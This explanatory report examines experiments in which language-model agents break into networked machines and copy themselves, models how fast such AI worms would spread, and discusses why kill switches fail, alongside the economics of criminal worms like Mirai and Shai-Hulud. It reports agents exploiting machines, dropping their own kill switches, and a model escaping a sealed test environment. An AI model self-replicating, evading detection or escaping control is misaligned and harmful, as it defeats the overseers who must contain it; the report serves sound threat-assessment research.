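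The agent achieved these strong results despite often failing. It named the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained administrator rights in only 44 percent. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code, for example with mismatched quotation marks or the wrong options for a tool. In another quarter, it knew what type of flaw to look for but could not find it on the machine.

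When one copy of the worm failed to break into a machine, another copy tried later and might use a different approach. The copies worked in parallel, reserved targets so that two would not attack the same machine at the same time, and shared any passwords they found, some of which worked on other machines. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, only about one machine in ten would remain uncompromised after four attempts. But real machines differ in difficulty, and the spread slowed as the easier ones ran out.

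Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a working copy 88 percent of the time, using tools the team had prepared. Because the worm could rewrite its code, the researchers checked its logs against outside inspections of the machines and counted only what both confirmed.

Earlier evaluators had dismissed models small enough to run on one graphics chip as too weak for this sort of work. Guan and colleagues suspect that such models already reason well enough to be dangerous and mainly lack specialist knowledge. Their harness supplies that knowledge when the model needs it, such as the exact syntax for attacking a particular kind of database. If they are right, a test that gives a small model only a command line will underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

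The researchers also prepared three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts. It did best on two Linux flaws, succeeding in 28 of 40 attempts, but these only give more privileges to someone already on the machine. The third flaw, in a programming tool called Marimo, lets an attacker in from outside, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts. For the two Linux flaws, the harness retrieved public instructions for exploiting them, so the model was applying a method someone else had worked out. Being able to use newly published instructions is still an advantage over a conventional worm, whose exploits are fixed at release.

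Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs its model on stolen hardware, but the evidence for this comes from a separate, smaller experiment. In that test, on machines with their own graphics chips, the worm set up its model and launched a copy in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. In the 15 main runs, a shared pool of the laboratory's own chips ran the model, which let the team run several copies of the network at once. The researchers argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, because the worm can always fall back on chips it captured earlier. This assumes that the attacker already controls machines with suitable chips outside the target network. The researchers concede that the pool may have made the spread look faster.

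### Television boxes and an open door

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested whether a worm could work without data-centre chips. They tested the hardware, the installation and the complete chain in separate experiments, whose results are easy to mix up.

For the hardware test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so they divided it among all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes. The researchers set this up themselves, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have done it.

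The researchers also estimated what a large botnet of such devices could do. Kimwolf, a botnet built largely from cheap Android boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

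A single cheap device can run only a much smaller model. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls part of his house and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The trial lasted one evening and proves little, but we can't assume that a model small enough to run on such a device could plan an attack.

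In the installation test, a model with nine billion parameters got another language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware has trouble with varied hardware because its author must prepare it for each kind of device in advance.

Zhou and Freeman tested the complete chain on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, inside a firewalled network. They placed a worm on one of the computers and instructed it to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Stronger models could also complete the chain. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves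 onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these smaller models did better at the installation step if earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success rising from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent afterwards.

Two simplifications limit what we can conclude from this result. The researchers had left a passwordless maintenance connection open on every device, so the agent never had to break in. GLM-5.2 also installed a separate model with eight billion parameters rather than a copy of itself, much as Claude had installed Qwen in Palisade's test, so the model that was good enough to do the work was not the one left running on the devices.

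Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the study on similar grounds. He noted that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the targets required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The instruction to spread is a fair objection to warnings about models that escape on their own, but it hardly matters for deliberate release, because an attacker would give the same instruction. The missing login is a more serious problem. Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their results an upper bound, and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They concentrated on installation because other tests had already covered finding targets and exploiting flaws.

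In Palisade's experiment in May, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters broke into a server and copied itself, but Zhou and Freeman found in October that models of that size could not complete the chain. Hardware probably explains the difference. Palisade's targets were Linux servers with powerful graphics chips, which standard software for running language models supports well. Anthropic's imitation Android devices were easier to enter but harder to install a model on.

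Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, still a few weeks away as of early December, if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say small models may be able to replicate on such devices soon afterwards. Palisade's figures make that rate believable, since Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model went from no working copies to 13 percent between one version and the next. But the forecast concerns the simplified test, and a small model could pass it and still fail on a device that requires a password.

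### Worms made of text

Experiments with prompt worms, such as Morris II and *AgentWorm*, avoid most of these difficulties. Neither worm has to break into a computer or install a model, because every victim already runs an AI application that reads messages and acts on them. Guan and colleagues say the model in such attacks is mainly the environment or the target, whereas their own worm uses a model to carry out the attack. These experiments therefore show a weakness in AI applications, but they are poor evidence on whether an agent could take over a network of ordinary machines.

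### From the laboratory to real networks

The experiments on copying between machines made different parts of the task easier.

| Experiment | How the agent got in | Who chose the target | What it copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Already had access | Researchers | Itself |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | One simple flaw per machine | Researchers | Itself |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | One simple flaw per machine | Researchers | A Qwen model |
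| Guan and colleagues | At least one planted weakness per machine | The agent | Itself, using a shared model in the main runs |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Connection without a password | The agent | A separate small model |

The most important difference from the real world is that every machine in the experiment was vulnerable. Guan and colleagues say this density is artificial, and that their experiment does not measure whether the worm can find rare vulnerable machines among well-protected ones. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the agent still succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts on those machines, 100 attempts spread evenly over the network would produce about four break-ins instead of 44. The worm would also spend most of its computing time on machines it could never enter.

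Each of Palisade's targets also stored the login details for its underlying machine where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. A real attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the operating system. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, but they did not test this.

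Neither team's agents faced a defender. FakeCorp had no antivirus software, no active firewall software and nobody monitoring it, and Palisade's targets lacked the usual filters and intrusion detection. Air and colleagues admit that their agents leave obvious traces, such as network scans, heavy use of graphics chips and transfers of about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. But they argue that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, and that defenders can't look for a fixed pattern because the agents moved the files in several ways. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a copy takes with the median of ten days that organisations took to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. This comparison probably makes the worm seem harder to detect than it is. The median includes many intrusions by people who try to stay hidden, and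 a program that scans a whole network and fails at more than half of its break-in attempts should be easier to notice.

Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided making their worm stealthy. It did not cover its tracks or limit its traffic, and they rejected improvements that would have helped it hide unless those were necessary to demonstrate the threat. A criminal would not hold back in this way, so a real AI worm may be quieter than the prototype. These runs do not show how much less a quieter version would spread.

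Computing power also limits these worms. The Toronto model needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and five of FakeCorp's 33 machines were meant to represent hosts with such chips. Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of chips in the relevant classes and that companies, cloud providers and research centres use them widely. Air and colleagues point out that only a small share of servers facing the internet have suitable ones. Together, these points suggest that a worm carrying its own model would spread most easily inside organisations that already run AI systems. Using television boxes would avoid the constraint only for an attacker who can accept very slow planning or a much weaker model.

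Outside experts have mostly doubted how far these results apply beyond the laboratory. Those who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade study worried less about AI systems getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate hacking techniques that already work. Guan and colleagues accept that their prototype is immature, but they attribute its limits to the small model they used and the stealth features they left out, and say better models will write fewer faulty exploits. Air and colleagues argue that hacking ability is advancing separately from their work, and cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sealed test environment.

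The experiments seem conservative in their choice of models. The Toronto prototype ran on a model from 2025, and Palisade's best performer dates from February 2026. Stronger models can get into machines that nobody prepared for them, as Anthropic's did during its evaluation mishap, but their developers can cut off access to them. A self-sufficient worm would need downloadable models, which researchers have so far tested only on machines they had left open or weakened on purpose.

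## How fast would an AI worm spread, and could its maker control it?

The Toronto prototype took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, while SQL Slammer infected 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet in less than ten minutes. An equation from epidemiology helps explain the gap and gives a rough idea of what a week-long laboratory experiment implies for a larger outbreak.

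### The epidemic equation

Researchers can describe the spread of a worm with the equation that epidemiologists use for an infection people can catch more than once:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here, I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number changes. N is the number of machines the worm is able to infect. β (beta) is the number of machines one copy infects per day while almost every target is still clean. 1 − I/N is the share of targets the worm has not yet reached, so growth slows as clean targets run out. γ (gamma) is the rate at which defenders clean infected machines. If defenders take four days on average to clean a machine, γ is 1/4 per day.

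Early in an outbreak, I/N is close to zero, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected machines then grows exponentially if β is greater than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by β − γ.

The ratio β/γ is the average number of machines a copy infects before somebody removes it, so the worm spreads only if the ratio is above one. The number of infected machines, I, eventually levels off at N(1 − γ/β), where new infections equal removals. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.2, half of the vulnerable machines would be infected at any time until defenders removed copies faster or fixed the weaknesses.

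### Code Red and Slammer

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the equation, leaving out cleaning, to Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each copy tried random internet addresses, but a programming error in the first version made all copies try the same ones, so that version infected few machines. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, report that the corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July. The internet measurement group CAIDA (2001) reported that it infected over 2,000 new machines a minute at its peak.

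Staniford and colleagues estimated that each server infected with Code Red initially found 1.8 others per hour. The worm stopped spreading at midnight and resumed on 1 August at 0.7 per hour. Its code had not changed, so they concluded that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. For a worm that picks addresses at random, this rate, β, is the number of addresses each copy tries per hour multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable, so patching lowers β.

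Slammer, released in January 2003, tried addresses much faster than Code Red, which had to wait for each address to answer. Slammer's 376-byte code fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so a copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) put the average at about 4,000 addresses per second for each copy. They counted roughly 75,000 infected machines. With about 4.3 billion possible addresses, that scanning rate gives four new infections per copy per minute. Their estimate from network data was seven, which is compatible with this figure because 75,000 is a lower bound.

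Slammer's reported doubling time was 8.5 seconds, against 37 minutes for Code Red. The 8.5 seconds is a minute divided by seven, but the equation gives about six seconds because new copies start infecting others at once. After three minutes, the worm's own traffic had clogged many networks and slowed its growth, but by then the slowdown hardly mattered. Administrators began to block the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but prevented few infections because it came so late.

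### Faster worms and quieter ones

Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms of this speed a year earlier. They noted that a worm spends most of an outbreak infecting its first 10,000 or so machines. An attacker could shorten this stage by preparing a list of likely targets, with each copy handing half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected. To avoid duplicate work, copies could also scan all addresses in the same shuffled order and jump to a new place in it whenever they met an infected machine. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that combined these methods with fast scanning infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a complete list of vulnerable servers could finish in under 30 seconds.

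"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) describes a worm that would be hard to notice because it makes no unusual connections. An infected website would infect its visitors' browsers, and each browser would infect other websites its user went to. File-sharing programs were even better suited to such a worm, since every user both sends and receives. In November 2001, about 5,800 computers at one university exchanged data with 9 million internet addresses through the program KaZaA. An attacker who controlled those computers and could exploit one suitable flaw in KaZaA might have infected around 9 million machines in a month without scanning for targets.

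Some of these methods would work for an AI worm. The Toronto copies already reserve targets to avoid duplicate work, and an attacker could start with many machines instead of one. An AI worm could also spread mainly through the connections its victims already use, though this would slow it down.

### From one machine to 100,000

The Toronto worm grew from one machine to about 21 in seven days, doubling every 1.6 days on average. At that pace, an outbreak would grow from 100 machines to 100,000 in about 16 days. At their early rates, Slammer would have grown that much in less than a minute and a half, and Code Red in about six hours.

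Nobody cleaned any machines during the Toronto trials, so γ was zero and the doubling time of 1.6 days corresponds to a β of about 0.43 per day. At that rate, an outbreak outside the laboratory would shrink if defenders cleaned infected machines in less than 2.3 days on average (1 divided by 0.43). The table shows the outcome at other speeds, assuming the worm has far more than 100,000 machines to infect.

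| Average time until an infected machine is cleaned | Doubling time | Time from 100 to 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| 10 days | 2.1 days | 21 days |
| 5 days | 3.0 days | 30 days |
| 3 days | 6.9 days | 69 days |
| 2 days | Shrinks, halving every 10 days | Never |

If defenders took ten days, the median detection time that Mandiant reported, they would barely slow the worm. But small gains in speed have a large effect once cleaning takes less than about five days, and people would probably look for a conspicuous worm sooner.

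Zhou and Freeman gave only "days" as the doubling time on household devices. If it were three days, growth from 100 to 100,000 machines would take a month, and cleaning machines within 4.3 days would be enough to reverse the spread.

### Why real outbreaks could differ

The 1.6-day doubling time is an average over a week in which the easiest targets ran out. If we correct for this by setting N to 33 in the equation, the early doubling time falls to about 1.2 days. Growth to 100,000 would then take 12 days, and defenders would have to clean machines within 1.7 days to stop the spread. A larger network would not run out of targets so quickly.

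The corrected curve still fits poorly. It puts the halfway point at day six rather than day five, because the worm's early growth was not exponential. Guan and colleagues describe it as linear, at roughly three machines a day. Twenty copies therefore spread hardly faster than five, which suggests that something other than the number of copies set the pace.

The most likely limit is computing power. Each target took hundreds of calls to the language model, and the 15 trials shared 30 graphics processors. With two processors per trial, the worm could plan only a limited number of attacks a day, however many copies were waiting. Easy targets also ran out, which may have slowed the spread too. If computing power was the only limit, each processor supported about 1.5 infections per day.

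A worm that ran only on captured chips would grow only as fast as it captured them. In FakeCorp, 15 percent of machines represented hosts with a suitable chip, and the worm set up its model on those in 69 percent of attempts. Each infected machine would therefore add about a tenth of a working chip on average, which makes β about 0.16 and the doubling time 4.4 days. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable chip, the doubling time would be more than two months, and even slow defenders could contain the outbreak. A server with eight chips would add much more, so the worm would grow fastest in places that run AI systems.

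The worm would also spread more slowly on the internet than it did on the test network, which was full of vulnerable machines that could all reach one another. Firewalls separate real organisations, so a worm might take over one company in days and then need weeks to get into the next. The trials measured only how fast the worm spread within one network. The equation treats all machines as equally easy to reach, which was roughly true of web servers in 2001 but isn't true of computers inside companies.

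But Guan and colleagues expect the doubling time to shrink as chips and models improve. If planning an attack became ten times faster, the doubling time would fall from 1.6 days to about four hours. An outbreak could then grow from 100 machines to 100,000 in a day and a half, and defenders would have to clean machines within about five and a half hours.

### Bulk, noise and patches

An AI worm is very large. The largest model in Palisade's test took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Transferring a file that size takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and under three hours at a tenth of that speed. The Toronto worm took days to double, so transferring the model slowed it less than planning did.

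The worm's size does more to expose it than to slow it, because defenders can look for large transfers. Guan and colleagues report that the prototype also left regular patterns. It contacted other infected machines through unusual network ports, installed the same kind of login key on its victims and reused stolen passwords from one machine to the next. The researchers warn that a future worm could delete logs and imitate normal traffic, since it already has administrator rights.

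Patching shrinks N less than it did with Code Red. Patching a server against Code Red removed it from the pool of possible victims for good, but many machines cleaned of an AI worm return to the pool, as the equation assumes, because they have other weaknesses. Each newly published flaw also adds machines to the pool. Attackers began exploiting the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure. Guan and colleagues, who tested the same flaw, think a worm that reads new advisories could also act within hours.

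Defenders can still reduce β by dividing their networks and requiring a fresh login for each connection, whichever flaw the worm exploits. Because the worm spreads slowly, they also have time to take these measures after the outbreak has begun.

### Speed or stealth

Slowing a worm down lowers its infection rate β, but may lower the cleanup rate γ by a larger factor because defenders take longer to find it. Suppose each copy of a worm infects 0.4 machines a day and defenders remove it after five days, so each copy infects two others. A version that spreads half as fast but stays hidden for 20 days infects four per copy. The slower version grows more slowly at first but ends up on 75 percent of vulnerable machines instead of 50 percent.

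A worm could also spread fast and then go quiet. Moore and colleagues pointed out that Slammer could have stopped scanning once it had infected nearly every machine it could, and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 of them. Administrators would have needed hours or days to find the infected machines, and might never have found some. An AI worm would gain less from this because it needs days of activity to reach that size.

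Which is better depends on what the maker wants from the machines. A botnet builder needs them to stay infected, while someone who wants to destroy data needs to reach many of them before the first victims raise the alarm.

### Switching it off

A worm's maker can try to keep control with a switch that stops all copies, an expiry date, a limit on targets, or a channel for sending new orders. Each has failed at least partly in past worms, and some are less reliable in an AI worm.

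Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, but machines with wrong clocks kept it going, and it revived on 1 August and came back every month. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, was programmed to stop on 1 October that year and did. An expiry date therefore works only if every copy reads the date correctly or the few that don't cannot restart the outbreak.

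A kill switch needs a signal that reaches every copy. WannaCry's signal was a web address, and someone other than its makers triggered the switch. Staniford and colleagues sketched a sturdier design in which copies pass the author's orders to one another, and each order carries a cryptographic signature that nobody else can forge. In a simulated outbreak among a million machines, the average copy knew of about four others once the worm had infected 95 percent of the machines. Even so, an order cannot reach a computer that is switched off or a network that blocks the traffic. Conficker's owners built a direct channel of this kind, and it reached only about a million of the machines they had infected.

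A maker can limit a worm's targets only as well as each copy can tell where it is. A conventional worm can check a machine's address or language settings. An AI worm could make finer distinctions, and Guan and colleagues think states might use this to select victims at scale. But a language model can be mistaken about its situation. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems in July 2026, for example, had been told that they were in a simulation.

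A worm that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, could drop its kill switch while repairing itself, and every copy it created afterwards might lack the switch too. Older worms mostly did not have this problem. An agent with full control of a machine can also disable any kill switch on that machine. Guan and colleagues could keep their safeguards elsewhere, but the maker of a released worm has none outside the machines it infects.

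The more copies there are, the more likely it is that some will ignore the kill switch. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy in 10,000 has lost its switch, since nobody has measured how often agents damage their own controls. With 100 copies, there is a 99 percent chance that all of them still obey. With 100,000, that chance is almost zero, and about ten copies would not obey. Throwing the switch would then remove 99,990 copies and leave the ten that ignore it, which could grow back to 100,000 in about three weeks at the Toronto pace.

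The only reliable way for a maker to stop an AI worm is to run its language model on a single server and shut that server down, but the police or the hosting company could also do this. If the worm runs its model on hijacked chips instead, no one can stop it this way, including its maker.

### Would slow growth put attackers off?

Slow growth is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to destroy data on a large scale. A copy that wipes its machine soon after arriving can no longer use that machine to attack others. In the equation, this has the same effect as cleaning the machine, so at the Toronto pace a worm that destroyed its hosts within about two days would die out. The attacker could instead have the copies wait and strike everywhere at once, but this would give defenders two or three weeks in which a single victim could find a copy, work out how it operates and warn everyone else.

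Criminals who want to use the machines may mind less. Conficker's growth caused some of its owners' trouble, and a worm that doubles every few days would give criminals time to correct mistakes while it was small. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each extra infection at zero because the worm steals the computing power it uses to plan attacks. But a criminal who controls a powerful graphics processor could instead mine cryptocurrency with it or rent it out, so each infection costs whatever the chip would otherwise have earned.

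If someone releases a worm out of curiosity or loses control of a test, slow spread limits the damage but may also make them careless. At the Toronto pace, one copy becomes 100 in about eleven days and 100,000 in under four weeks. Someone who meant to stop the worm once it became dangerous would have the best chance in the first two weeks, when there would still be little sign of harm.

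## Which criminals still use self-spreading code, and what do they earn from it?

Criminals never stopped using self-spreading code, but Johansmeyer's list of very costly attacks leaves out programs that take a little from each of many victims. Air and colleagues call self-propagating malware "already a routine part of the threat landscape". Criminals use it to build botnets that they rent out, to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, and to steal software developers' passwords and access keys. The incomes that researchers and police have published are surprisingly small.

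### Botnets for hire

Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created the Mirai botnet in 2016. Mirai searched the internet for video recorders, security cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. It peaked at over 300,000 devices, according to Security Affairs. Its creators advertised it on hacking forums as a service for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. In September 2016, such an attack knocked KrebsOnSecurity, journalist Brian Krebs's site, offline for several days. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) later reported that Jha had told a friend that a customer rented tens of thousands of infected devices for the attack.

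Mirai's creators then published its source code and turned to click fraud, a quieter business in which infected devices imitate people clicking on advertisements. It brought in about $180,000 in bitcoin. Prosecutors count the click-fraud machines as a second botnet. If that botnet was about as large as Mirai at its peak, the creators earned about 60 cents per device.

Breaking into these devices by hand would have paid very little. At ten minutes each, 300,000 devices would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and $180,000 would work out to $3.60 an hour. A program can try the same short list of passwords at every address for almost nothing. The owners had little reason to notice, because a camera keeps working while it floods a website with traffic.

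Krebs, one of the targets of the attacks, spent four months investigating and named Jha and White in January 2017. All three men pleaded guilty that December, when they were 20 or 21 years old, according to the U.S. Justice Department. A judge gave each of them five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution, SecurityWeek reported. Jha also agreed to give up 13 bitcoin. They avoided prison after helping the FBI with other cases.

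Later operators have run the same business on a larger scale. The U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet* describes a network of 65,000 to 95,000 devices that allegedly carried out more than 370,000 attacks between April and August 2025. Prosecutors estimated that an attack of typical size lasting 30 seconds could cost its target $500 to $10,000. They charged a 22-year-old, and investigators took control of the botnet the day they searched his home.

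Four bigger botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, were competing for the same weak devices by early 2026. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Cloudflare (2025), which protects websites from DDoS attacks, found distributors renting out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

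Kimwolf's operators earned money by selling attacks, installing other companies' apps on infected devices, and selling access to the devices' internet connections, according to Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*. This access, known as a residential proxy, lets buyers make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. Kimwolf's sellers offered unlimited use for $1,400 a month. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had already described Aisuru's operators adapting their malware to sell residential proxies. Like Mirai's move to click fraud, this newer business attracts less attention than record-breaking attacks do.

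Mirai and Kimwolf both spread automatically, but their operators ran part of the process from their own servers, so neither is a worm in the strictest sense. Devices infected with Mirai found new victims, and the operators' server then installed the program on them. Kimwolf can search an infected device's local network for more devices, but its operators also reached victims from their own servers, through companies that sell residential proxies.

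Police could seize that central machinery, and on 19 March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against all four botnets. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Aisuru had been issuing about 1,559 attack commands a day. The commands stopped overnight, and when Bitsight could observe the botnet again almost four weeks later, Aisuru averaged 521 a day. The operators later spread a new proxy program whose copies find their command servers through Ethereum, a public blockchain where no domain company can suspend an entry. In September 2026, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) described the wider result as fewer but more intense attacks.

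Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, in May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which had named him in February, reported that he had done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. He had also drawn attention by threatening the researchers tracking him. The botnet business has outlasted its operators because the supply of weak devices does not depend on any of them.

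### Mining on other people's servers

Mining a cryptocurrency means doing calculations that the currency's network rewards with new coins. Mining uses a lot of electricity and computing time, so it appeals most to people who don't pay for either. In 2020 a group called TeamTNT released a worm that looked for cloud servers on which Docker, a program for running packaged software, accepted commands from anyone on the internet. According to Bisson (2020), the worm installed itself along with a program that mined Monero, a currency that is hard to trace. TeamTNT had copied code from another worm, Kinsing.

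The best available figures come from Sysdig, a cloud security company, which examined one TeamTNT campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* reported that the group had used more than 10,000 machines and that Sysdig had found $8,120 in ten of its cryptocurrency wallets, or about 81 cents per machine. The group may have had other wallets that Sysdig did not find. The campaign added about $430,000 to the victims' cloud bills.

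Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) described this kind of theft as "low risk, high reward". TeamTNT's members seem not to have worried much about the police. The group wrote its name into its code, and some members posted on social media in fluent German, as Trend Micro's *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT* showed. TeamTNT announced in late 2021 that it was quitting, though researchers later saw attacks that resembled its work. The reward was high only relative to the effort. Once the worm was running, each new server added a little income, and the operators did not have to contact the victim or find a buyer.

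A mining worm is easier to notice than a proxy program because it slows the server and raises the bill. But a company that rents many servers may still take weeks to notice, and then it will usually delete the miner and fix the setting rather than report a loss of a few hundred dollars to the police.

TeamTNT's worm also copied the keys to victims' Amazon cloud accounts. Researchers at Cado Security sent decoy keys to the group's server, but nobody had tried them by the time the company published its findings. The researchers suspected that the attackers were either checking keys by hand or had a fault in their automation. A stolen key can be worth far more than the mining income from one server, but the attackers first have to find out what it gives them access to.

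### Stolen keys in the npm registry

The Shai-Hulud worm went after passwords and access keys from the start. It spreads through npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for them. If it finds one that lets the developer publish on npm, it adds itself to that developer's packages, and people who install the new versions pass it on. It doesn't need a flaw in the victims' software, because programmers routinely install updates written by strangers.

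The worm first appeared in September 2025 and again in November, and hit hundreds of packages. The waves of 2026 were faster. On 11 May attackers published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages in five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. Eight days later they published 639 versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. The security firm Dataminr reported that OpenAI was among the companies breached in May and that the 172 packages had 518 million downloads between them. That total must include downloads of harmless earlier versions, so it is a poor measure of how many computers the worm reached.

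Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the May waves to a group called TeamPCP. In KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a Google analyst described the group as a "peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one person at its centre. Australian police arrested two alleged members, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. According to ramimac.me's transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the police said that the group's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials, and that cleaning up would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

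The men seem to have earned very little by comparison. The group's spokesman, whom KrebsOnSecurity calls Ellis, said he had made about $20,000 in total and had left in March 2026, before the largest waves. He first looked for help making money from stolen GitHub credentials, then advertised access to hacked networks on criminal forums. The group also extorted some victims. Ellis had an obvious reason to understate his income, and one of the charges against the 21-year-old concerns proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. But even $100,000 would be only 20 cents per stolen credential.

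A few keys are worth far more than the average. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, said that the November 2025 wave had probably exposed its developers' keys. Someone used them to publish a tampered version of the company's browser extension and stole about $8.5 million (The Hacker News, 2025). The theft emptied 2,520 wallets, according to SC Media's *Nearly $8.5M pilfered from Trust Wallet in Shai Hulud malware attack*. Nobody has publicly shown that Ellis or his associates took the money.

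This lopsided distribution makes automatic spread well suited to stealing keys. A thief can't tell in advance which of a thousand developers holds a key worth millions, and attacking them one at a time might take years. With a worm, the thief can steal every key it finds and sort them later. Sorting the keys seems to have been harder for TeamPCP than stealing them, and the same may have been true for TeamTNT.

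Shai-Hulud was also the most conspicuous of these programs. Publishing hundreds of packages in an hour alerts every company that scans the registry, and TeamPCP did little to avoid attention. The worm's source code became public on 12 May, according to Akamai. The group then offered $1,000 in Monero for the largest attack using it, measured by downloads of the infected packages, and promised to buy any useful access that contestants obtained. Dataminr saw the contest as a way to recruit talent.

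Within days, researchers found four malicious packages from imitators, with about 2,600 downloads a week, according to TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain*. Phoenix Security found that the imitator who used the worm itself had changed little except the server address and encryption key. Another of the four packages installed a botnet for denial-of-service attacks. Much as with Mirai, publishing the code let people run a worm they could not have written.

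Defenders have made it harder for the worm to spread through the registry, but they have not stopped it. In late July GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, made its automatic update tool wait three days before fetching a new version. The delay gives scanners time to find and remove a bad package before most people install it. Even so, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that a single hijacked GitHub account led to infections in hundreds of packages in early August. Two weeks after the arrests, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a known version of the worm had turned up in four more releases. *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) described another case in October.

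### When a worm pays

All of these programs relied on many targets having the same weakness. The cameras had factory passwords, the cloud servers had the same open interface, and the developers all published through one registry. One method worked on each group, so each new infection took almost no extra effort.

The average victim's machine earned only 60 or 81 cents, about what a programmer paid $50 an hour costs for one minute, so negotiating with the owner would not be worth the time. Criminals can live on such sums only if they can make money from each machine without anyone's agreement, for example by using it to mine coins or carry a customer's traffic, or by stealing a key from it that they can sell. The economics of ransomware are different because someone usually has to bargain with the victim.

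There is less evidence that these criminals face a low risk of arrest. TeamTNT seems to have, but police identified the alleged operators of Mirai, Rapper Bot, Kimwolf and Shai-Hulud, most of them within about a year. Public cases may overstate the risk, since a careful criminal with a small, quiet worm would rarely make the news. Still, these operators behaved as if they underestimated the danger or did not care much. Ellis had used a nickname that researchers linked to TeamPCP on a site where hackers report flaws legally. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity that such people take risks a professional gang or an intelligence service would consider unacceptable. The operators were nearly all in their early twenties, and the Mirai sentences may not have frightened those who came later.

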